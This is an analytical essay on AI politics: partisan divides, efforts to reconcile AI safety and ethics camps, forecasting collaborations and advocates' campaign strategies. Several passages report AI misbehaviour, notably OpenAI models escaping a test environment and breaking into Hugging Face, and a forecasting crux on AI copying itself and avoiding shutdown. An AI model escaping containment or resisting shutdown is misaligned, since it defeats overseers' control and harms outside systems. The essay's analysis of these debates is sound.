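Sorting proposals under two labels makes the conflict look sharper than it is. Copyright and the creative industries accounted for 36.1% of the regulating proposals, and rules meant to be compatible with innovation for another 23.7%. A speech defending musicians' royalties counts on the same side as one demanding a ban. Even in 2026, AI and work made up well under 1% of parliamentary speech, so many parties have hardly begun to argue about it. The study leaves out speeches about catastrophic risk that don't mention work,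 and it ends before the slowdown calls of September.

Politicians appear more divided on AI than the public does, as they do on climate change. But speeches and surveys measure different things, and legislators who speak about AI probably feel more strongly about it than those who don't.

Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties of the same family to call AI an opportunity and propose policies to enable it. They can't show that taking office causes the difference, but ministers are held responsible for economic growth and have reason to sound confident. If the same pattern holds in the United States, Democrats may become less critical of the AI industry when they next hold the presidency.

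## Attempts to find agreement between the camps

Most voters want safeguards on AI, whichever party they support. The sharper disagreements are among people who study AI, build it or campaign about it. Since 2023, some of them have tried to narrow these disagreements by looking for policies that all sides can support or by working out exactly where their beliefs differ. They have found shared policies fairly easily but have seldom changed each other's beliefs.

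### Safety and ethics as a false binary

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Its critics included AI ethics advocates, who also want limits on the industry but thought the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and ignored harm that AI companies were already causing.

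*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the popular picture of two opposed camps is false, but accepts that the differences are real. Safety advocates generally think that people will eventually build autonomous systems they can't control. Ethics advocates consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future, and this disagreement leads to many disputes about money and attention. Their values also tend to differ. Safety advocates mostly want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics advocates give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

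Both camps distrust AI companies, blame competition and weak accountability for much of the harm from AI, and support many of the same rules. The divide also cuts across left and right, since some people on each side take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously. Bristow and colleagues worry that people will adopt their group's whole set of views, leaving fewer who partly agree with both sides.

They also concede to the ethics side that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful, attracts investors and lets them call for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on present ones. Some ethics advocates want safety advocates to acknowledge this before they cooperate. That seems fair, because a person can acknowledge it and still believe that extinction is possible.

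Research papers on AI safety and AI ethics ignore the other field much more often than they attack it. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field's arguments and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. About 95% did little of either. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 combined the fields' concerns without engaging with the other side's arguments, 59 did both, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack, but fewer than one in 60 ethics papers did so.

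The exact counts are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and often disagreed with the model's output until they had read the explanations it generated. They also left out "sociotechnical" safety research, where links between the fields are most likely, and the online forums where much of the argument happens.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of co-authorship links stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. But about half of the researchers in the network had used terms from both fields, so the boundary is less strict than those figures suggest. Advice to stop fighting would change little in this literature, because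 the two groups would still need reasons to work on the same problems.

### Testing a disputed claim

Bristow and colleagues recommend testing disputed claims wherever possible, since reliable evidence leaves less to argue about. Ethics advocates, for example, complain that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

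In a University of Zurich study, some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but that participants were still much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses.

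This is good evidence against one version of the complaint. But the experiments measured the worries of people who had just read headlines, and a person can easily worry about two things at once. Ethics advocates are also concerned about regulators, funders and journalists, who have limited time and money. A legislator with room for one AI bill has to choose, so concern about extinction could still crowd out concern about discrimination in lawmaking, even if it does not among the public.

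### Surprising validators

Bristow and colleagues also advise people to be "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. Their examples include an ethics advocate who acknowledges that some of the recent excitement about AI is justified, and a safety advocate who criticises colleagues for dismissing harms short of extinction. People who privately hold mixed views may then realise they are not alone.

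The closest test of this advice comes from party politics rather than the AI debate. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans. Each person chose a political issue, wrote down their view and discussed it with an AI chatbot in up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a supporter of the person's own party or the other party, and to agree or disagree with the person's view.

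Before the conversation, participants rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other on a 100-point scale. Talking with an opponent who agreed with them narrowed this gap by 5.3 points, or 11%, compared with talking with an ally who agreed, mostly because people felt warmer towards the other party. An ally who disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, but mainly by making people feel colder towards their own party, and this did not work for Republicans. In both cases, people also came to see the parties as closer together on the issue, but their own positions did not change.

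The effects on dislike had disappeared when 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least a month later. People had also enjoyed these conversations less than those in which an ally agreed with them. Kim and colleagues think repeated conversations might have a lasting effect, but they did not test this.

If the results carry over to AI, a safety advocate who supports a rule against biased hiring software will earn more goodwill from ethics advocates than one who only criticises other safety advocates. They may not, because the AI camps are not political parties, and talking to a chatbot differs from hearing a known opponent take a political risk. Still, the experiment shows that affective polarisation can fall without any change in policy views.

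### The policies of 2024

Other researchers tried to turn the overlap between safety and ethics into legislation. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argue that the feud was helping technology lobbyists in Washington. They point out that a venture capitalist's manifesto listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" together as the enemy. They propose six policies that each camp could support for its own reasons, and these have since had mixed success.

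| Policy proposed in August 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expertise within government | New York's law on frontier AI provides for an oversight office, and three bills in Congress would create a federal regulator |
| A better science of measuring AI's abilities and dangers | The same three bills would require evaluations of advanced AI |
| Independent audits | California dropped them from its 2025 law but has since passed laws to certify evaluators and register auditors; six companies have promised to hire auditors |
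| A public system for tracking incidents, with powers to investigate | California requires companies to report a few kinds of serious incident, but exempts the reports from public records requests |
| Disclosure by developers of high-stakes AI | California requires it of the largest frontier developers, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws |
| Clear liability for harm | One bill in Congress would make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models |

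Disclosure has made the most progress and liability the least, roughly as expected if opposition grows with the cost to companies. The table can't show whether cooperation between the camps helped, because scandals, lobbying and the expert report in California also influenced these laws. Safety groups and groups closer to the ethics camp jointly supported SB 53, which is at least consistent with Arnold and Toner's hopes.

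An ethics advocate could fairly conclude, however, that the shared programme has delivered more of what the safety side wanted. Arnold and Toner wanted disclosure from companies whose AI affects people's rights as well as their safety, but California's frontier law focuses on catastrophic risk. In 2024 ethics advocates won a separate Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring, but Colorado repealed its broader law on algorithmic discrimination.

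### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The other major dispute is over how much AI will change the world, and how soon. In April 2025, two widely read works gave very different answers. The scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes systems that automate AI research and soon far exceed human ability. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to arrive gradually.

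That July, people from both sides attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find few. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint article, which the others rewrote until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which sets out 11 points of agreement.

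Several of them refer to "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which the article defines as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. The table covers the seven points where the agreement left the most unresolved.

| Subject | What both sides accepted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It will spread fairly gradually through the economy | How soon strong AGI will arrive |
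| Strong AGI within ten years | The world would not be normal | Whether a laboratory could build it without a long period of learning from the real world |
| Existing tests of ability | AI might beat experts on nearly all of them by 2027 or 2028 | How much a high score reveals about useful work |
| Everyday tasks | AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Whether such flaws will last five to ten years or much longer |
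| Alignment (training AI to act on human values) | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would work on systems far more capable than people |
| Critical systems | Current AI must not have independent control of them | Whether people could safely hand over important decisions later, after rigorous testing |
| Automated AI research | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would lead to rapid improvement at all |

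The remaining points of agreement are that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that its spread through the economy is generally good, that governments need their own technical expertise, and that developers should have to disclose their safety measures. Both sides also wanted regular independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

The last row of the table shows their main dispute. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles are outside the software, in the slow work of testing and adopting AI, so a system could not remove them by improving itself.

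Some of what the two sides agree on may be wrong. The article predicts that AI will still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI systems solved long-open problems in mathematics in 2026. Its forecast about tests looks much better. Models had started to reach the ceiling on most major benchmarks by April 2026, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Kapoor and Narayanan can accept that result without abandoning their view, because they never thought high scores meant that AI could easily replace workers.

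In their newsletter, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is surprisingly hard to find a middle ground between "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027". Each gives a coherent account of how technology changes society, so a mixture of the two may contradict itself. If their own view is wrong, they say, it is probably entirely wrong. They therefore consider shared policies more important than shared beliefs. They also suggest that their view may already be the moderate position readers want, though any participant in the debate could easily claim this.

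### What would change their minds

An adversarial collaboration is a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results in March 2024. The project brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it might.

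Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, recommended by the project's funder and by members of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

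| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Within 1,000 years, AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

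The groups' views barely converged, and many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

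The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar testing organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of opponents started 22.7 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to bring them only about 1.2 points closer.

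The two groups were also waiting for different evidence. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of harmful behaviour, while the concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. It is not clear that this is the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted, because escaping a test is different from a model copying itself or resisting shutdown.

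The institute had earlier run a larger tournament. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had greatly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that occurred. This weakens the case for trusting their forecasts of AI's abilities, but it does much less to settle the dispute about catastrophe, because sceptics in the collaboration already expected very powerful AI by 2100, and progress in many abilities turned out to be a weak crux.

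The collaboration had 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how typical opponents would behave. Most of its questions will have answers in 2030, when it will at least be clear which group was better at predicting the near future.

### Where the arguments diverge

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied public conversations instead of asking opponents to meet. In *Why They Disagree*, they used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show, said about AI risk between 2018 and early 2026. The models broke each argument into its premises and sorted them into facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about cause and effect, and values. They then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

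On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and 11% about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Disputes about jobs followed a similar pattern, with forecasts making up nearly half of the root disagreements. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions, because speakers disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

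The method is limited because one host chose all the guests, and because speakers left more than 40% of their value premises unstated, so the software had to infer them. The comparison of optimists with pessimists also provides little evidence about the quarrel between safety and ethics advocates, many of whom are pessimists for different reasons. Bristow and colleagues may therefore be right that values matter in that quarrel.

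Koçak and colleagues suggest that research can narrow disagreements about causes and that new evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts, unless the dispute becomes a conflict over identity first. The Forecasting Research Institute's results are a reason for caution, because opponents may disagree about an empirical question and still expect the evidence of the next few years to change their views very little.

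### When beliefs do not converge

People who take part in such projects often learn something without changing sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. The forecasters also learned that they agreed much more about the next thousand years than about this century, and they committed to answers that others can check in 2030.

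Outsiders may gain more than the participants, because they learn which policies make sense whichever camp is right. Koçak and colleagues likewise offer their method mainly as a guide for observers.

Bristow and colleagues also recommend forums that involve the public, such as the Alignment Assemblies run by the Collective Intelligence Project. One well-known format is the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a group, give its members balanced information and time for discussion, and then ask the same questions again. This would test more directly than an ordinary survey whether people's views on AI converge as they learn more. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that organisers should ask a third time some months later, because an effect measured at the end of an event may not last.

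### Is shared ground too vague to make law?

People may agree about "transparency" or "oversight" only because nobody has defined the terms. Bristow and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, a general idea that most people accept, and a conception, a particular interpretation of it. Two people may both support transparency, but one may mean that a company publishes a summary of its tests and the other that inspectors read its internal files. A law on transparency has to choose between such interpretations.

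The joint article leaves nearly all such choices open, including which companies should disclose information, how quickly they should report an incident and what they should pay for breaking the rules. Arnold and Toner are slightly more specific, suggesting that federal agencies buy some kinds of AI only if independent auditors have certified it. They also admit that their six policies would be hard to achieve and would not amount to a full programme for governing AI.

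Even so, legislators have turned ideas this general into law, as California did with SB 53. But they weakened the bill while settling its details, and the law then failed to cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Vague agreement can therefore produce a law, contrary to the objection, but the law may be weak.

Both camps in the joint article could support a law that requires audits of AI models, but they might disagree about one that specifies what happens when a model fails. If an auditor found that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, Kokotajlo and Lifland might want the government to stop its training, because they fear that companies will lose control of systems they are still developing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise mainly when people use AI, so they might prefer limits on the model's use and better defences against disease.

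Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that cooperation can create a false consensus or weaken regulation, and accept that confrontation is sometimes the better choice. Their data show that the safety and ethics fields are far from sharing proposals on enforcement. Among the papers that linked the two fields, 13 of the 38 from the safety side discussed the knowledge and powers that public oversight needs, but only one of the 21 from the ethics side did.

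## The dispute among AI safety advocates over taking sides

AI safety advocates agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how to campaign. Some want to court both parties and avoid anything that looks partisan. Others oppose building a popular movement at all, and a third group wants a public campaign that deals only with AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks it is a mistake to fear polarisation when a policy is popular. Two of these positions rest mainly on the history of climate politics, which can also be used to test the other two.

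### Courting both parties

Jeffrey Heninger, who blames the American partisan split over climate on avoidable choices, has used his research to advise other movements. His most important advice is to make allies in both parties, among congressional staff and think-tank analysts as well as politicians. He also warns against giving up on a party once a split begins. In 1995, after Republicans had won the House, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism, so environmentalists could still have approached the others. In 2006, Al Gore could have made his documentary with a Republican who supported climate policy, such as John McCain.

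Heninger also thinks that when advocates lose a fight over a badly designed bill, it harms their cause by giving opponents something to rally against. Local campaigns can win support from both parties more easily, since the national parties seldom have a position on a particular dam or power plant. Advocates should keep facts separate from policy demands, because people who reject the demands may otherwise reject the facts too.

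Heninger compared AI safety to climate change in the 1980s, when most people had not made up their minds. The comparison fits less well now because party leaders began to take opposite sides in 2026, but agreement is still possible in some places. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, reports that Illinois enacted its frontier AI law almost unanimously that July. The law requires annual independent audits.

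In Congress, early alliances achieved less. The revised FRONTIER Act has none of the Republican sponsors who backed the first version. The two sides knew each other, but that did not settle what each wanted in return for its support. This is a problem for Heninger's advice, which explains how to find allies but gives much less guidance on how far to compromise to keep them.

### The case against a mass movement

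In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued that organising the public would do AI safety more harm than good. He thinks people join movements for broad ideas and specific demands, and feel betrayed when the demands change. But AI safety advocates have to change their demands as the technology changes. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, for example, would now have an unworkable demand. The Brexit campaign united people with very different motives around a single goal, and their support did not transfer to other causes. AI safety has no such goal, and few people will march for a policy like whistleblower protection.

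The movement would also lack a visible measure of success, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, which lets them move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without seeming to abandon their cause. Some apparent victories for the AI safety movement could even be harmful, such as a company agreeing not to release its best models while continuing to use them internally.

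Leicht expects other causes to take over a movement in this position. Many people would join because they dislike technology companies or worry about inequality, and politicians could satisfy them with rules that do little to prevent catastrophe. AI safety would also lose its genuine public support and the credibility of its experts. Senators took opposition to the 2025 moratorium seriously because they believed it came from ordinary voters. If AI safety groups had organised the callers, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed them as hired. Leicht reports that administration officials already discount advice they can trace to the field's main funders.

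Leicht instead recommends narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as artists worried about copyright. The model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by supporting laws against child sexual abuse material. A British precedent offers some support for this approach. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father's campaign over harmful content on Instagram helped to produce the Online Safety Act, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* uses this case to show how a narrow harm can lead to broad rules, but concedes that a similar path is unproven for frontier AI.

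Events since Leicht wrote have borne out part of the warning about reputation. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the 20-year-old whom police arrested had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. PauseAI condemned the attack. The field's experts don't seem to have lost much influence, though, because by December members of Congress were proposing stricter AI bills than ever before. But dangerous behaviour by AI models probably did more to produce those bills than any campaign, so the attack may still have done some damage.

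The climate record gives limited support to the fear that protest causes a backlash. Social Change Lab, a British group that researches social movements, commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each around the Just Stop Oil protests of spring 2022. Its *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss* reports that the expected backlash against climate policy did not appear. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* found that reading a news article about such protests had weak effects on opinion.

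Research on the "radical flank" is about how militant groups affect moderates in the same cause. Leicht accepts that moderates can gain, but only if the public sees them as separate, which is unlikely when both have the same funders. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation and helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Those protests were non-violent, and Rogers also thinks violence can taint a whole movement, which is closer to Leicht's concern.

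### The case for organising widely

Organisers who favour a mass movement argue that policies won without public attention can easily be removed the same way, especially when the industry is spending heavily on elections. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how experts working inside governments won an American executive order in 2023 and provisions of the European Union's AI Act. The Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU moved to delay and weaken the Act.

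Alex McCoy, who leads outreach to the left at the advocacy group Humans First, expects Congress to act on AI whether or not AI safety advocates take part, so the organised groups that do take part will shape the law. McCoy regards job losses, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of the same problem that worries AI safety advocates, which is that a small number of executives have enormous power and few constraints. The AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* makes a similar case from the AI ethics side, arguing for campaigns about AI's effects on people's material lives.

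Organisers with experience of climate politics disagree about its lessons. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who began in environmental policy, learned not to let an industry set the terms of the debate. His group welcomes anyone who supports a pause, whatever their worry about AI, and wants to keep its message bipartisan because climate change became a partisan issue. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, fears that people who misunderstand the problem would overwhelm an alliance with wider anti-AI groups. He cites the dispute over how much water data centres use as an example.

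*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, argues that climate advocates relied for too long on graphs and fear, which produced denial and helplessness. The climate movement grew when schoolchildren and a group of older Swiss women who went to court made climate their own issue. The paper also warns against waiting for a disaster to bring change. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to change on the scale of the problem, because it takes a movement to keep up the pressure after news coverage fades. AI now has alarming incidents and plenty of policy proposals, but no large movement.

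This is a reasonable account of how to mobilise supporters, but it doesn't explain how to avoid a party split. During the years of the school strikes, worry about warming rose among American Democrats while Republicans remained unconcerned. A movement can strengthen one party's commitment without persuading the other. Democratic support was enough to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, but it was not enough to protect the law afterwards.

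The campaigner also notes that a handful of companies lead AI development, whereas climate change has billions of emitters, so a smaller movement might be able to influence AI. But many people want what AI companies promise, such as cures for diseases, which people did not expect from oil.

A London march in February 2026 shows both the appeal of a broad coalition and the difficulty of keeping one focused. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a group that concentrates on AI's existing harms and whose founders include a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. About 300 people marched, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the environment was one of the subjects marchers raised most often, and one speaker, who had won a lawsuit against Apple over its app store, hardly mentioned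 AI.

Rogers thinks the climate movement can contain very different groups because they share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. A 2025 article by Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence argues that protests about AI remain local and disconnected. A pause could serve as a shared goal, but Pull the Plug's aim is democratic control of AI. Its *Let People Control AI*, which announces another march for 5 December 2026, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, environmental damage and harm to marginalised groups, but does not mention extinction or loss of control. Leicht predicted this drift, although Pull the Plug never presented itself as an AI safety group.

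### The Social Change Lab trial

Organisers need to know which concerns lead people to act. In 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, covering eleven possible harms from AI. Participants read about harms from this list, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives several scores from the resulting index of willingness to act.

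| Harm from AI | Willingness to act (index) |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction had the lowest score of all the harms. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when a harm was happening now or affected others they cared about. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as intentions.

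According to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*, the Lab found that AI-enabled warfare worried people most, while environmental damage scored highest for moving them to act. People mentioned job losses first without prompting, but job losses did comparatively little to move them to act. Reading about AI-enabled warfare also raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Advocates may therefore get further by explaining how a catastrophe could happen than by saying that everyone could die.

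*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction again came last, in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about their own death, find exponential change hard to imagine, and see nobody to rescue in a story where everyone dies. The two studies agree on extinction but differ on jobs, so neither alone is a sound basis for choosing a campaign's main theme.

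The Lab's result does not show that people will keep acting. Signing a petition at the end of a survey takes a few seconds, while joining a group or changing a vote takes much more. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab itself listed the risk that messages that work in a controlled setting would fail in real campaigns. Other research gives reason for that concern:

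- LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a climate field trial with 350,000 people. When asked, people said they would respond to gentle messages, but urgent instructions worked better.
- Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, studied nearly 1.3 million posts that linked to petitions. Outrage went with wider sharing but not with more signatures.

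The trial also can't show how Americans would respond, or whether someone angry about a data centre would support audits of frontier models. It doesn't measure polarisation either, and the most mobilising message could easily differ from the least polarising one. For example, a message about environmental damage might win more signatures in Britain but lead American Republicans to see AI safety as a left-wing cause.

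The results also concern the public, not legislators. ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, argued openly about the risk of extinction and persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. An argument that works poorly in a petition may still persuade a member of parliament in a private meeting.

### One cause only

*AI safety can't afford a second cause* accepts public campaigning but argues that it should stay on one subject. It describes an imaginary astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be right, but people will start to doubt that she believes in the asteroid.

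The essay separates "load-bearing" politics, which covers what AI safety requires, such as licensing, treaties and control of computing power, from "hobby" politics, which covers everything else, from immigration to the Middle East. Under the essay's rules, AI safety organisations would take no position on hobby politics and make no endorsements, except perhaps over AI safety. The more publicly individuals represented the field, the quieter they would keep about other causes.

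The climate evidence for this is weaker than the essay implies. Environmental organisations today often take liberal positions on unrelated subjects, as Heninger also complains. But American legislators were already dividing over the environment by the early 1990s, so causes that activists took up later can't explain the original split. Those causes may still have deepened the division or made it harder to repair.

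The boundary between the two kinds of politics is also unclear in the cases that matter most. A view on abortion is plainly separate from AI safety, but a campaign against job losses or chatbots that harm children is about AI without aiming to prevent catastrophe. The rule excludes most of the messages that did well in the two message tests if such a campaign counts as a second cause, and otherwise permits most of what broad organisers want to do.

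One reader replied that the left has favoured restraint on AI for years, and that safety-minded people who kept away from the left went to work for the companies instead. The essayist answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which contradicts the main premise of AI safety, and pointed to Republicans who worry about AI, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. With Republicans in the White House until at least January 2029, their concern is a practical reason not to join the left outright. It is a less persuasive reason to refuse help from left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders, who talks about extinction himself.

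### When a policy is already popular

In late November 2026, after the Democrats had won Congress, Garrison Lovely argued in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026) that advocates were worrying about the wrong thing. He agreed that it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety, but argued that when a partisan politician embraces a popular policy, the politician looks better and the policy looks no worse.

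Lovely's main evidence is that Trump has given way twice in his second term under intense partisan criticism, over tariffs and over what Lovely calls the occupation of Minneapolis. Both policies were unpopular, so the criticism hurt him. Partisan criticism of Joe Biden's unpopular border policy likewise did not make him want a looser one. And when Sanders opposed Flock's network of cameras that read number plates, many right-wing social media users said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him.

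Lovely concludes from this that advocates should make AI as prominent an issue as possible, with help from anyone who has a large audience. Many of the largest audiences are partisan. He recommends funding right-wing groups as well, and doubts that many of them would refuse money because the donor also supports the left. Lovely's reasoning depends heavily on Trump, who could do more than anyone else to slow frontier development but would be reluctant to do anything he thought would hurt the stock market.

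The examples are suggestive, but they concern policies whose effects people could see in shop prices or on their streets. Voters would notice less from a regulation to prevent a future catastrophe. Climate politics is also a counterexample, because the American parties divided over the environment after large majorities of both had supported more spending on it. Merkley and Stecula's evidence on cues from Democratic leaders supports the same conclusion. Lovely could reply that the energy tax of 1993 was unpopular, so his rule did not apply. That is fair, but it means his rule depends on support for a particular bill, including its costs, and polls about AI safeguards seldom mention costs.

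Events in the autumn of 2026 fit both Lovely's view and the fear of polarisation. In September, Trump went from dismissing AI safety warnings to signing a safety accord, which looks like a response to pressure. But the partisan gap on the pace of AI seems to have widened over roughly the same period. Pressure may have moved the president while his party's voters became less worried. Lovely's argument is mostly about policy, and Heninger's warning is about what happens when power changes hands.

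### A conservative case for caution

The right has not settled its view of AI either. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, Andrew Day (2026), a senior editor at The American Conservative, argued in that magazine that people should take the dangers seriously. Day had become convinced it was now established that AI agents act outside their instructions, with the Hugging Face break-in as the most prominent example. Day thinks a threat to digital systems threatens everything that relies on them, including much physical infrastructure. AI safety advocates share these concerns, and a reader can accept them without accepting left-wing views on anything else.

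Day's article also shows how much partisanship can hinder agreement. Day concedes the point to the left in the title and calls it embarrassing to agree with Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist at The New York Times. Before defending Klein's view of AI, Day complains about Klein's past writing on sexual consent and on online hostility towards white people. Day still reached the same conclusion as Klein, as Lovely would expect, but Klein's other causes plainly made that harder, which is the danger described in the essay about the astronomer.

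One magazine editor's views are weak evidence about Republicans in general. Day disagrees with the magazine's executive director and describes a right-wing consensus forming against "AI doomerism". The article is better evidence that conservatives can still argue for caution in their own publications without leaving the movement. By the late 2000s, far fewer people on the right were opposing climate sceptics in this way.

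### What would tell the positions apart

Each position makes predictions that events in the next few years could contradict.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Court both parties | Laws with early sponsors from both parties last longer, and support falls in the party that was left out | Republican sponsors abandon bills they helped to write, whatever the terms |
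| Build no mass movement | Protesters' demands drift away from catastrophic risk, and experts lose influence | A large movement wins audits or limits on frontier models |
| One cause only | People trust advocates less once they hear their views on unrelated subjects | An advocate's other causes make no difference to members of the opposing party |
| Accept partisan allies | Republican voters keep supporting safeguards after Democrats campaign for them, and Trump gives way | Republican support falls as Democratic politicians speak more about AI |

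The new Congress will test Lovely's view. When polled in September, before the Democrats' victory, most Republicans put safety before innovation. If that majority holds through a year of Democratic hearings and bills, Lovely's case will look much stronger. If it shrinks while Democrats' support rises, opinion on AI will be following the course that opinion on climate change took during the Kyoto debate. Pollsters would have to repeat the same question and also ask about a particular bill, since general support for safety could survive while support for the bill collapsed.

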